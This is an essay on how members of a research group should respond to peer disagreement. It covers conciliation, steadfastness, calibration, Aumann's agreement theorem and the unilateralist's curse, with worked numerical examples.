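# When research groups should keep dissenting views despite peer disagreement

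## Three questions a divided research group faces

Peer disagreement is disagreement between people who are equally well placed to judge a question. Philosophers began to study it systematically only in this century, and they have mostly asked what a person should believe after learning that a peer disagrees. In a research group, members also have to choose what to work on, and the group has to choose what to do.

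Suppose five equally able researchers have the same data about an effect and are considering two explanations for it, A and B, exactly one of which is right. Four of them have a credence (a degree of belief, from 0 to 1) of 0.8 in A, and the fifth has a credence of 0.3. The average is 0.7. What should each researcher now believe about A? What should each investigate? And what should the group do if it has to act before anyone knows which explanation is right?

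Suppose all five decide that the average is the best number they have, and move to 0.7. That settles what they believe, but they still have to divide up the work. Say that if A is right, five people working on it would establish it within a year with probability 0.90, and four people with probability 0.85, because a fifth pair of hands adds little. If B is right, one person working on it would establish it with probability 0.40. With everybody on A, the group's chance of finding the right explanation is 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.63. With four on A and one on B, it is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.715. So the group does better with somebody on B, although nobody in it thinks B is likely to be right. (Other numbers would reverse this. If one person had only a 0.1 chance of establishing B, all five should stay on A.)

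Suppose the group must decide whether to start a treatment that works only if A is right. Success would bring 1 unit of benefit, and failure would do 5 units of harm. With a credence of *p* in A, starting is worthwhile only if *p* × 1 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 5, which requires *p* to be above 5/6, or about 0.83. The group should hold off at a credence of either 0.7 or 0.8, so the majority and the dissenter can agree on what to do while still disagreeing about A.

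An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) illustrates another reason to keep belief and action apart. A doctor's colleagues find surgery and medication evenly matched for a patient. She can suspend judgement about which is better, but she can't suspend the decision in the same way, because the patient goes without surgery while she deliberates.

### Peers and their options

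Pursuing an explanation means spending research effort on it, whether or not one believes it. A conjecture is a theory that someone puts forward to develop and test, even if they don't think it is probable. In the example, the researcher who works on B is pursuing a conjecture to which she gives a credence of 0.3.

When applied to beliefs, conciliation means moving one's credence towards that of a peer who disagrees. If the dissenter moves from 0.3 to 0.7 and the other four move from 0.8 to 0.7, all five conciliate, though she moves four times as far as each of them. Steadfastness means keeping one's credence after learning that a peer disagrees. Deference means adopting another person's judgement because it is theirs, and not because of their reasons. If the dissenter listens to the others' argument, finds a mistake in her own analysis and moves to 0.8, she has not deferred.

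Philosophers differ over how far a conciliator has to move toward a peer's view. The Equal Weight View, the most demanding version of conciliationism, requires two peers with credences of 0.7 and 0.3 in a claim to both move to 0.5. This changes their confidence in the claim but leaves its content the same. If one friend calculates each person's share of a restaurant bill as $43 and another gets $45, both should become less sure of their own figure, but neither has reason to believe the share is $44.

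An epistemic peer is someone as well placed as oneself to judge a given question. One peer may have more experience and the other more time or fewer distractions, so long as the advantages roughly cancel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between being equally likely to judge a question correctly and being equally likely to be right if the two people disagree. A person may think that a colleague is as likely as she is to judge correctly whether the planet is warming, but also think, before hearing the colleague's view, that if the colleague denied it, the colleague would be wrong with probability 95%. By contrast, two students may know that, on the maths problems where their answers differed, each was right 40% of the time and both were wrong the other 20%. Neither has reason to think she is more likely than the other to be right the next time they disagree. The pressure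 to conciliate is clearest for people like the students, who, before learning each other's views, would have considered themselves equally likely to be right in a disagreement.

### Why disagreement is evidence of a mistake

The restaurant bill example comes from the philosopher David Christensen. The friends have been equally good at such sums in the past, and neither is unusually tired or drunk. At least one of them has made a mistake, and nothing outside the sum itself suggests which.

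Each friend learns something here about how reliably the two of them have read the bill, not a further fact about the bill itself. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, which is evidence that bears on a person's reasoning or on what her other evidence supports. The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* is a pilot who calculates from her gauges that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while the person still feels clear-headed. Pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time. Many philosophers hold that she should lose confidence in her answer, even though the altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, and it would certainly be reckless to head out over the ocean relying on that answer. Others,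 including Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, hold that her belief about the fuel should follow the gauges, which support exactly what they supported before.

Chen and Worsnip argue in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* that a peer's contrary opinion can also be ordinary evidence about the disputed claim. If they are right, disagreement has a second effect that hypoxia lacks, and a researcher who is satisfied that her own reasoning was sound still has her peer's opinion to weigh.

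Error is harder to identify in credences than in a bill, since neither 0.8 nor 0.3 is simply false. If the data support just one credence in A, at least one camp has misread them. But scientific data often allow more than one reasonable reading, in which case perhaps nobody has reasoned badly. Following Christensen, Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025) reply in *The puzzle of scientific disagreement* that the disagreement is still evidence of inaccuracy. In the example of the five, 0.8 is the more accurate credence if A is true, and 0.3 is if A is false. One camp is therefore further from the truth than the other, however well both reasoned, but their disagreement alone doesn't show which.

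### Calibration and knowledge

A group might follow the member with the best record instead of averaging. One common way to judge a record is by calibration, which is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated person gives each of a set of claims a 70% chance of being true, 70% of them turn out to be true. The table shows three invented forecasters who each judged the same 100 hypotheses before a laboratory tested them and found 30 to be true.

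| Forecaster | Stated probability | Hypotheses | Proved true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Ben | 90% | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Ben | 15% | 80 | 12 | 15% |
| Carla | 90% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Carla | 10% | 80 | 18 | 22.5% |

Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated. Ana gives each of the hundred hypotheses the same probability, the rate at which hypotheses of this kind succeed (the base rate), so her estimates don't help a laboratory decide which to test first. Ben picks out 20 hypotheses, of which 18 are true. Carla is badly overconfident, and nobody should take her 90% at face value. But the hypotheses she favours succeed twice as often as the average one, so she is more useful than Ana to anyone choosing what to test.

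Even if the dissenter turns out to be the best calibrated of the five, the others can't tell from this alone whether her 0.3 reflects something she has noticed about A or only her sense of how often explanations like A fail.

### The puzzle of scientific disagreement

According to Cocchiaro and Trpin, two branches of philosophy give researchers in this position opposite advice. Epistemologists, who study what it is rational to believe, mostly tell disagreeing peers to conciliate, because neither has a better claim to being right. Philosophers of science often defend researchers who don't conciliate. Joseph Priestley, for example, kept believing in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly give off, despite strong evidence against it, and many naturalists resisted Darwin's theory until they died. Such people may have been unreasonable individually and still have helped science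 as a whole by keeping alternatives alive and delaying a consensus that might have been mistaken.

Working scientists don't obviously feel a conflict between losing confidence when peers disagree and valuing that disagreement. *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement* (Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2017 survey of 3,367 people, including climate scientists and astrophysicists who study cosmic rays. One item asked whether respondents sometimes lose confidence when equally well-informed experts hold significantly different opinions. On a scale from 1 (complete disagreement) to 7, the astrophysicists averaged 4.5 and the climate scientists 3.6. Both groups leaned towards agreeing that disagreement can be good for their field, at 5.5 and 4.5 respectively. People who reported losing confidence were also somewhat more likely to call disagreement healthy (a correlation of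 0.23), so at least some respondents hold both attitudes. The climate scientists may respond differently to a colleague's dissent on a less political subject, because they were asked only about climate change, where they often meet pundits posing as experts.

Cocchiaro and Trpin's main case is a public dispute between two epidemiologists in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Neil Ferguson led the COVID-19 response team at Imperial College London. Johan Giesecke, once Sweden's state epidemiologist, was advising the Swedish public health agency. They disagreed about the infection fatality rate (the share of infected people who die) and about whether severe restrictions would do much to reduce deaths in the long run. In an interview with UnHerd (2020) in late April, Ferguson put the British rate at 0.8–0.9% and said that most epidemiologists agreed with him. Four days later, Sayers (2020)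 reported that Giesecke, who knew roughly what Ferguson's figure was, still thought the true rate was much lower, "perhaps as low as 0.1%". At Ferguson's rate, ten million infections would lead to 80,000 to 90,000 deaths, and at Giesecke's, perhaps as few as 10,000.

One question is whether the people who disagree are peers. Cocchiaro and Trpin prefer to count two people as peers if they are in equally good positions to judge, which in science they take to mean similar rates of success and failure in the field. A stricter standard, on which peers must share all their evidence, training and ability, would remove the puzzle because no two scientists meet it. Cocchiaro and Trpin reject that standard because it would leave nobody with any peers, in science or outside it. By their own standard, primatologists at the Max Planck Institute in Leipzig and at Kyoto can be peers on a question about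 ape gestures, even though the two institutes run and interpret their experiments very differently. Scientific institutions also provide some outward signs of peerhood, such as comparable posts, publications and grants. When experts on a European grant panel settle a proposal's score by taking the plain average of their own scores, they act as if they were peers.

Some of this is weak. Publications and grants measure career success, not whether someone is right, and a panel may average its scores because averaging is quick. In April 2020, no one had a record of estimating this virus's fatality rate. But these doubts don't help the steadfast scientist much. If neither man had good reason to think himself better placed than the other, each was in much the same position as someone facing a known peer. If one was better placed, the other had even more reason to change his view.

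Cocchiaro and Trpin doubt that Ferguson's appeal to the majority excuses him. Many of the relevant papers were unreviewed preprints, so he was probably counting the epidemiologists he knew of, who may have shared his background and assumptions. The same worry applies to the group of five. If three of the four researchers at 0.8 had taken the number from the fourth, the group would contain only two independent judgements, which average 0.55.

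A year later Sayers (2021) interviewed Giesecke again. Giesecke conceded that he had overestimated how fast the virus would spread and had not expected a vaccine within a year. Sayers put the fatality rate for countries like Britain and Sweden at between 0.5% and 0.9%, far closer to Ferguson's number. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022), a systematic analysis, cites an estimate of 0.78% to 1.79% for high-income countries, though it also found that the rate varied more than thirtyfold around the world, largely because some populations are much older than others. When Sayers asked whether rejecting lockdowns had also been a mistake, Giesecke said no, pointing to open schools, surviving small businesses and a population that had changed its habits mostly without legal compulsion. He may have been wrong about the policy too, and Cocchiaro and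 Trpin cite research finding that stricter measures would have significantly reduced the human toll in Sweden. But his case for the policy had never rested only on the fatality rate, so a better estimate of the rate was not enough to settle whether the policy was right.

Cocchiaro and Trpin don't claim to solve the puzzle, but they suggest that much depends on whether more evidence is coming. Two friends who disagree about whether a distant car was a Jeep or a Land Rover should both become less sure, while two teams with rival accounts of a rare disease may do better to continue their own lines of work until someone can settle the matter. They therefore think Ferguson and Giesecke may well have been rational to hold firm, since their dispute may have encouraged different lines of research and helped test two public health strategies.

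These benefits, though, came from what people studied and what governments did. Two teams can work on rival accounts of a disease while considering both equally likely, and Sweden could have kept its schools open on the advice of someone who put the fatality rate at 0.5%. It would take a further argument to show that Giesecke also had to keep believing the rate was 0.1%.

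## The case for deferring to the best-calibrated members

In the spring of 2020, a conciliator would have told Ferguson to lower his estimate of the fatality rate and Giesecke to raise his, whatever either man recommended about schools. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* argues for a demanding version of this advice, in which a person's credence in almost any claim should follow the balance of opinion among their peers and people better placed to judge. On this view, their own conviction should count for no more than one peer's. Better judges' views should count for more, so a person should split the difference with an equal but adopt a clear superior's view in place of their own.

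### Adam, Beatrice and the oak

Lewis's main argument concerns two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally well placed to judge whether a certain tree is an oak. After they have shared all their reasons, Adam still has a credence of 0.8 that it is an oak, and Beatrice has 0.4. Oliver hasn't seen the tree and knows only their credences and that they are peers. He has no reason to favour either of them, so he says 0.6. Adam and Beatrice know everything that Oliver knows, so it seems that they should give the same answer.

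An obvious objection is that Adam and Beatrice have seen the tree and Oliver hasn't. Lewis answers that Adam's 0.8 and Beatrice's 0.4 already reflect what each of them saw. If Adam starts from 0.6 and then moves up a little because the leaves look like oak leaves to him, he counts what he saw twice.

One can work out how much accuracy they gain by meeting in the middle. Score a credence by its squared error, which is the square of its distance from the truth, where the truth is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Write *t* for the truth, *x* for each person's estimate and *m* for the average of the estimates. Then for each person:

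*x* − *t* = (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*)

Square both sides and average over everyone. The cross term disappears, because deviations from an average sum to zero. What remains, after rearranging, is:

(*m* − *t*)² = average of (*x* − *t*)² − average of (*x* − *m*)²

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the variance of the estimates. Suppose the tree is an oak. Adam's estimate of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 and Beatrice's estimate of 0.4 has a squared error of 0.36, which average 0.20. The variance is 0.04, since each estimate is 0.2 away from their average of 0.6. The squared error of 0.6 is 0.16, which is 0.20 − 0.04. If the tree is not an oak, the squared error of 0.6 is 0.36, which is 0.40 − 0.04. In both cases, the squared error of 0.6 is 0.04 lower than the average of Adam's and Beatrice's squared errors, and this reduction grows with the square of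 the gap between their estimates.

The average, 0.6, is only better than the expected result of picking one of the two estimates at random. Adam's 0.8 is still better than 0.6 if the tree is an oak, and Beatrice's 0.4 is better if it isn't.

Suppose Adam uses his own credence to work out which number to report. He expects 0.8 to have a squared error of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and 0.6 to have one of 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.20, so he expects moving to the middle to make him less accurate. Beatrice will expect the same about moving from 0.4, because the credence used to calculate expected squared error always has the lowest expected error. Only someone like Oliver, who starts from 0.6, expects 0.6 to be the most accurate. So the arithmetic is a reason for Adam to move only if he ought to set his 0.8 aside while he judges how reliable he and Beatrice are.

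### Setting one's own reasoning aside

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that people who disagree with an equally reliable peer ought to move toward the peer's view. Suppose two meteorologists have studied the same data with the same models, and their past forecasts have been equally accurate. One puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. If asked that morning who would more likely be mistaken in such a disagreement, each would have said that both were equally likely to be. Each also knew that they would have a convincing-looking argument for their own forecast. Since they expected this, having such an argument now gives neither of them a reason to change their mind about who is more reliable.

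In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), Adam Elga argues against favouring one's own judgment in a disagreement by imagining two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never find out who won. Suppose one of them is entitled to be 70% confident that she is right whenever they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, she should expect to have been right in about seventy, so she should be very confident that she is the better judge, even though she has only compared her friend's answers with her own. Elga thinks this is absurd, even if she really is the better judge, because nothing she has seen shows it.

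Someone who sets aside her own reasoning can still treat some disagreements differently from others. If a friend works out that each person's share of a restaurant bill is $450, and that is more than the entire bill, one can ignore her answer. Christensen explains why this is consistent with setting aside one's reasoning. The belief that a share can't exceed the total rests on a much more reliable kind of check than mental arithmetic, and the friend almost certainly hasn't made that check. A third party could also take into account this difference in how the two people reasoned. In a research group, a dissenter who has rerun an analysis from the raw data may have a reason to hold her ground against colleagues who haven't, but she loses that reason if they reran it too and still disagree.

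Christensen describes two doctors who disagree about a seriously ill patient, though both may be reading the evidence reasonably. Theory A is simpler, and theory B fits the data slightly better. One doctor gives A 65% because she cares more about simplicity, and the other gives it 35%. If A is right, the patient's best chance is an excruciatingly painful treatment. If the first doctor grants that her colleague's 35% is just as well supported as her own 65%, it's hard to see how she can prescribe that treatment on the strength of her 65%. Unless she thinks her colleague puts too little weight on simplicity, she should move toward her colleague's figure. This seems right when a patient has to undergo the treatment. It is less clear that it settles what the doctors should believe if nobody has to act, and people who think evidence can permit more than one credence will want to resist the argument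 in that case.

### What Aumann proved

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved a theorem that seems to rule out this sort of disagreement. Two people share a prior if they would have the same credences given the same information. If two such people each update correctly on private information, and their resulting credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal.

Common knowledge requires that both people know the two credences, that each knows the other knows them, that each knows the other knows that, and so on. Aumann gives an example to show that anything less is not enough. The example is easier to follow with cards. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and the question is whether it is the 1 or the 4. Ruth learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Sam learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1.

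Ruth knows that the card is 1 or 2, so her credence is 1/2. Sam knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so his is 1/3. Ruth can work out Sam's credence because he must have learned that the card isn't 4. Sam can work out Ruth's because she would say 1/2 whether the card was low or high. Each knows the other's credence, but they still disagree because Sam doesn't know whether Ruth knows his.

When they share their estimates, Sam announces 1/3, so everyone learns that the card isn't the 4. Ruth says her estimate is still 1/2. If the card had been the 3, she would have known it was high and not the 4, and her estimate would have dropped to zero. Sam therefore learns that the card is the 1 or the 2 and moves to 1/2, so they agree.

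The proof starts from all the possibilities that remain open as a matter of common knowledge. Ruth's credence in the claim must be the same in all of them, or it wouldn't be common knowledge. If her credence would be 1/2 whatever she had learned, then the claim has a probability of 1/2 across all these possibilities taken together. The same reasoning applies to Sam, and since they share a prior, his credence must also be 1/2.

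In a passage that Econlib (2015) quotes, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson describe another person's opinion as a powerful summary of everything that person knows. This argument for deference fits Ruth and Sam, who disagree because they have seen different things. But Adam and Beatrice have shared all their evidence. If they had the same prior and updated correctly, they would already agree, so either their priors differ or at least one of them has reasoned badly, and Aumann's theorem covers neither case. Aumann noted that people who respect each other do disagree heartily about probabilities. One might take this as evidence against common priors, though he thought systematic biases in how people update could also explain it. He also wrote that reconciling probabilities makes sense as a way to exchange information, but not if people have "innate" differences in priors.

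Aumann also did not prove that people should average their credences. Lewis repeats an example from the computer scientist Hal Finney. Two coins are tossed and both land heads. Two people each see a different coin, so each gives a credence of 1/2 that both are heads. On hearing the other say 1/2, each becomes certain, because someone who had seen tails would have said zero. Averaging would have left them both at 1/2.

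### How much weight a good record deserves

Elga's view covers unequal advisers as well as peers. Before thinking an issue through, a person estimates how likely an adviser would be to get it right if the two of them disagreed, given the circumstances. If they then disagree, that estimate should be the person's confidence that the adviser is right. For example, if a friend can't think straight in the heat, and the person expected her to be wrong in 80% of their hot-weather disagreements, the person should be 80% confident that she is wrong in this one.

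Complete deference is rarely right, even towards someone excellent. Elga would defer to his weather forecaster about snow, but if she predicted that it would rain eggplants, he would decide that she had lost her mind. And if he had been secretly seeding the clouds, he should replace her 5% chance of rain with whatever she would say if she knew about the seeding. Likewise, a researcher with unshared data should ask what her best colleague would think after seeing it. Lewis suggests that she then show people the data. If their views barely change, she has probably overrated it.

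Even when a group knows who its best judge is, it usually does better to give the others some weight. Suppose two researchers estimate the same quantity, and their errors are independent and centred on zero, with a variance of 1 for the better researcher and 4 for the other. A plain average of their estimates has an error variance of 1.25, which is worse than the better researcher's estimate alone. But if the group weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its error variance, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined estimate has an error variance of 0.8, which is better than either researcher's alone.

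A group can estimate these weights from people's records, but calibration alone won't tell it enough. Both Ana and Ben, the invented forecasters from earlier, were perfectly calibrated, so a laboratory that deferred to its best-calibrated member would have no way to choose between them. Squared error does separate them. The average squared error over a set of probability forecasts is called the Brier score, and on the same hundred hypotheses Ben scores 0.120, Ana 0.210 and the overconfident Carla 0.218. (Lower is better.)

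Carla comes last, but if the laboratory reads her 90% as 60% and her 10% as 22.5% from now on, and she keeps making the same mistake, her score improves to about 0.188 and she overtakes Ana. It therefore makes sense to correct for people's habitual over- or underconfidence before deciding how much weight they deserve. (It is a further question whether a good record on forecasts like these also picks out people with good theories.)

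Researchers have tried this on a large scale in forecasting tournaments. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast geopolitical events either by trading in a prediction market or by stating probabilities in a poll, alone or in teams. Over two seasons and 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the markets once the researchers favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to forecasters with better records, and recalibrated the pooled number. The result supports weighting over simple averaging, but the researchers made all three changes together, so it doesn't show how much the weights contributed. Recalibration can matter because, as Finney's coins illustrate, the average forecast tends to be too cautious when several people each hold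 a different piece of the evidence.

### Experts who don't know how good they are

Someone with an excellent record may not be sure that her opinions are the ones to follow. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that this uncertainty creates problems for the usual definitions of deference.

Suppose that either A or B is right and a group gives each a credence of 0.5. The group knows that one colleague will have a credence of 0.9 in A if A is right, and 0.2 if B is right. She doesn't know this about herself. According to a principle that philosophers call Reflection, deferring to her means adopting whatever credence she has. But if she says 0.9, the group should become certain of A rather than move to 0.9, because she would have said 0.2 if B were right.

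A popular fix, New Reflection, is to adopt the credence the expert would have if she learned that hers was the expert opinion. This gives the right answer in this example, but it also permits a group to defer to someone whose credence in A is 0.2 when A is right and 0.8 when B is right. She passes the test because she too would become certain of the truth if she learned that hers was the expert opinion. Yet anyone who let her choose between even-money bets on A and B for them would lose every time.

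Dorst and colleagues propose that we defer to someone when, for any decision, we would rather she make it using her opinions than make it ourselves using our own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition on estimates, which they call Total Trust. Under this condition, if we learn that the expert's estimate of any quantity is at least some number, our own estimate should be at least that number too. They also prove that deference is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than ours on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

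Deferring to someone can involve letting them make a decision as well as adopting their estimate. It can also be limited to one subject. For example, a research group could let one member decide which samples to discard without giving her special say over which theory to test.

### When any one team can act

If several teams can each take an irreversible step alone, deference matters even when nobody changes their mind. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents who all want what is best for everyone and can each launch an initiative that affects the rest. They show that if each agent acts on its own judgement, someone will launch the initiative more often than is optimal.

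Suppose five teams could each release something harmful, such as the recipe for a dangerous pathogen, and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging it as safe. The probability that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so there is a 41% chance that at least one team releases it. If the teams vote and release it only with a majority, at least three of them have to make the mistake, which has a 0.9% chance of happening.

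This can happen even when no team is careless. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares it to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because every other bidder valued the item less. Similarly, the team that goes ahead is the one that was most optimistic about the release, and the other teams' decision to hold back is some evidence that it was too optimistic.

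Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a principle of conformity to discourage acting alone. The principle is less demanding for a dissenter than conciliation. A team can keep believing that a release is safe but hold back because most of the other teams disagree.

Following the principle does harm when the majority is wrong. Suppose that the release would be beneficial and that each team has only a 30% chance of seeing this. There is an 83% chance that at least one team would go ahead, but only a 16% chance that a majority would. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that history contains many such cases, and notes that the original paper concedes that the historical record doesn't support the principle. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the 41% as a general argument for majority rule, because that figure depends on the release being harmful and on most teams being able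 to tell. The case for conformity is strongest where a wrong release would do far more damage than a wrong delay.

### Where deference runs into trouble

The case for deferring assumes that people can tell who their peers and superiors are. Elga thinks that in deep disagreements they often can't. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and about related questions, such as souls, rights and when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants. Ann thinks Beth has been wrong about nearly all the related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion. Elga says that if Ann set all of those questions aside, she would lose so much of her outlook that she would have no definite opinion of Beth left. He uses this to defend the equal weight view against the charge that it would force everyone to suspend judgement about everything controversial.

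Elga's defence concedes a lot, because it implies that people should defer most to those who already agree with them on neighbouring issues. He replies that they should still listen to everyone's arguments, and that few people agree with their own side about everything. That may be enough for a group whose members share most of their assumptions. But if the group has split into two schools, each can discount the other's judgement because of what it sees as errors on related questions, and keep its own view.

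Lewis considers someone who has sided with one camp of macroeconomists after a few months of reading, though the macroeconomists themselves disagree widely after years of study. An outsider who thinks the camps are equally capable has almost no reason to change his mind because one more amateur has joined one of them, even if he is that amateur. Elga doubts that Ann can ever take this outsider's position, but Lewis thinks she should try. Scored predictions would help if both schools accepted them as a fair test, but rival research programmes often haven't made any.

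Finding the right experts can be just as hard. Lewis notes that in the early 1940s, explosives specialists would have denied that anyone was about to build a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, while Manhattan Project physicists would have said the opposite. One needs to know that the question is about physics to know which group to ask. Lewis admits that this starts to look like working on the problem oneself, but thinks it is often still quicker than studying the physics.

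Shared errors limit how much averaging helps. If people's errors are independent, averaging ten estimates cuts the typical error by a factor of about 3, and averaging a hundred cuts it by a factor of 10. If any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average of *n* estimates is *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n* times the variance of one. With *r* at 0.2, ten people cut the typical error by a factor of 1.9 and a hundred by only 2.2, and the factor can't exceed 2.24 however many people are added. Shared errors also weaken voting. If the five teams all rely on one flawed safety test, they will misjudge the release together, and the chance of a wrong majority goes from 0.9% back up to 10%. Elga says that 99 peers who have independently reached another answer should far outweigh one's own, but this depends heavily on their being independent.

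A group's possible bias doesn't by itself give a dissenter much support. When people dismiss a field as biased, Lewis asks them, "How are you better?" If the whole group trained in the same place and picked up the same blind spot, the dissenter probably has it too, and everyone, including her, should be less confident. She gains an advantage only if she can show that she avoided the shared error, for instance by using a different instrument.

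Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, find that several obvious ways of making "equal weight" precise are untenable. One difficulty is that plain averaging gives different answers depending on whether people average before or after learning new evidence. Suppose Adam and Beatrice average their credences to 0.6 and then learn something that is four times as likely if the tree is an oak. They move to 0.857. If they learn it before averaging, Adam moves to 0.941 and Beatrice to 0.727, and their average is 0.834. *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009) traces two unwelcome consequences of Elga's framework to an order effect of this kind. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead of the credences fixes the problem for plain averaging, and Adam and Beatrice then end up at 0.867 in either order. Lewis accepts that straight averaging isn't quite right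 and expects a better rule to give results close to it. The results are close for Adam and Beatrice, whose first compromise becomes 0.62 instead of 0.6, but Finney's coins show that they can't always be.

Weatherson points out that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position that able philosophers reject, which raises the question of whether its defenders should give it up. Lewis concedes that views like his are in the minority among epistemologists. He exempts the principle from itself, which he admits is inelegant, but adds that many other theories also run into trouble when applied to themselves. Christensen told 3:16 AM in an interview that he was significantly less confident in conciliationism than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed it, and joked that he was probably still more confident than it allows. The objection counts against holding the view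 with great confidence. A research group that adopts pooling because pooled estimates have done better can check that against its own results, so the objection has less force there.

Deference can also be circular. If Adam believes whatever Beatrice believes, and Beatrice believes whatever Adam believes, they can settle on any number regardless of what the tree is like, so someone has to look at the leaves. Lewis accepts that a community in which everybody deferred would find no new evidence and have no new ideas. He answers that each person should keep two numbers. Adam keeps 0.8 as his own judgment and uses 0.6 when he has to bet. He should usually report the 0.8 to other people, because if everyone passes on a figure that already includes everyone else's, the group counts some people's evidence more than once.

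## The case for holding to one's own belief

Lewis would let Adam keep 0.8 as his private judgement about the oak, so long as he bets at 0.6. Defenders of steadfastness think Adam may sometimes bet at 0.8 too. Their side has done well lately. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin 2025) defends conciliation but acknowledges that a critic has already written its "obituary". Defenders of steadfastness give very different reasons for their view, though, and some of these reasons support a lone dissenter much less than they support the majority she disagrees with.

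### Right reasons and total evidence

Kelly (2006) argues in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* that people can sometimes defend keeping a belief that others reject, even when they claim no advantage over those others. On the right-reasons view, what a person should believe depends on what the evidence supports. If two peers disagree and one has read the evidence correctly, she may keep her belief, and only the other has to change.

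Suppose the data support a credence of 0.9 in some claim. One researcher accepts the claim, and her peer, who has the same data, rejects it. Once they share their conclusions, they also know that she judged the claim true and he judged it false. Since neither has the better track record, these two judgments seem to cancel out, leaving the data, which still support 0.9.

Even if this is right, it lets her keep her full confidence only when a single peer disagrees. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time on questions like this, and treat their opinions as independent evidence (a simplification, because they have all studied the same data). Each opinion then shifts the odds by a factor of 7/3 towards the view it supports. The data put the odds at 9 to 1 in favour, and her own opinion offsets the first peer's. A second opposing peer lowers the probability that she is right to 0.79, a third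 to 0.62 and a fourth to 0.41. So someone who had read the data perfectly, but disagreed with the other four members of her group, would conclude that she was probably wrong.

The right-reasons view is also hard to follow. A researcher who misread the data feels just as sure as the peer who read it correctly, so he won't realise that he is the one who has to change. Another problem is that if her reasoning entitles her to discount one peer, it seems to entitle her to discount any number of them.

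Kelly later moved to a less extreme position. In *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence* (2010), he defends the total evidence view, on which the rational response to disagreement depends on both the original evidence and people's opinions about it. An even split among peers now counts as a reason for less confidence, and the opinions of enough independent peers can overwhelm the original evidence. But a peer who judged that evidence correctly still has to revise their view less than one who didn't.

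His main objection to the equal weight view is that it makes rational belief too easy to get. Suppose the data support a credence of 0.3 in a hypothesis, but two researchers misread them and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 0.8. If that makes 0.8 rational, they have gained a rational belief just by talking to each other, even though both misread the data. *Disagreement and Easy Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a defence of conciliation on which only people whose beliefs were rational to begin with have to conciliate. This avoids the bad result, but the two researchers think their beliefs *are* rational, so they would conciliate anyway.

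In the group of five, with four researchers at 0.8 and one at 0.3, what the total evidence view recommends depends on what the data support. If they support 0.3, everyone should end up below the group's average of 0.7. If they support 0.8, the dissenter should move above 0.7. Kelly gives no formula for how far, and nobody in the group can apply his view without first deciding what the data support, which is what they disagree about. I think this makes the view more useful for judging a researcher afterwards than for advising her at the time.

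### When the evidence permits more than one answer

Permissivism is the view that the same evidence can rationally support more than one credence. The opposing view, uniqueness, is that it can support only one. Rob Parisien, an orthopaedic surgeon, applies the distinction to fractures. Two surgeons with the same evidence about a patient can both be rational in giving different odds that the bone will heal without an operation if permissivism is true, but not if uniqueness is.

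Permissivism fits cases like Christensen's two doctors, who weighed simplicity and fit with the data differently. If it is true, the four researchers at 0.8 and the one at 0.3 may all have reasoned well. But evidence that permits both of these credences may still rule out others, such as 0.99.

In *Peer Disagreement and the Limits of Coherent Error Attribution*, Tebben (2013) rejects permissivism, the view that the same evidence can permit several incompatible beliefs. If Rachel believes there is a book on the table because she seems to see one, she takes her reasons to favour that belief over its rivals. If she thought they permitted the rivals equally, he argues, she would have no reason to hold this one. He also cites Roger White's objection that permissivism would let people pick among the permitted beliefs at random. A permissivist can answer that Rachel chooses by her own standards,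 so a researcher who prizes simplicity isn't choosing at random when she favours the simpler theory.

The researcher's standards may still lead to the truth no more often than her colleague's. Suppose one of them favours simple theories, the other favours theories that fit the data closely, and both kinds have held up equally often in their field. She then knows that her way of weighing evidence has been no more accurate than his, which is a reason to move towards his view even if she reasoned faultlessly. Permissivism, the view that the same evidence can rationally support different conclusions, gives her the strongest defence when no such record exists, but she then also has the least evidence that her standards work.

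### Self-trust and its limits

According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, steadfast views are attractive partly because they let people trust themselves and stop others from vetoing how things seem to them. Lougheed (2019) revisits the objection, which Elga tried to answer, that conciliation would spread scepticism too widely, including to people's most cherished political, ethical and religious beliefs. But a belief being hard to give up isn't evidence that it is true.

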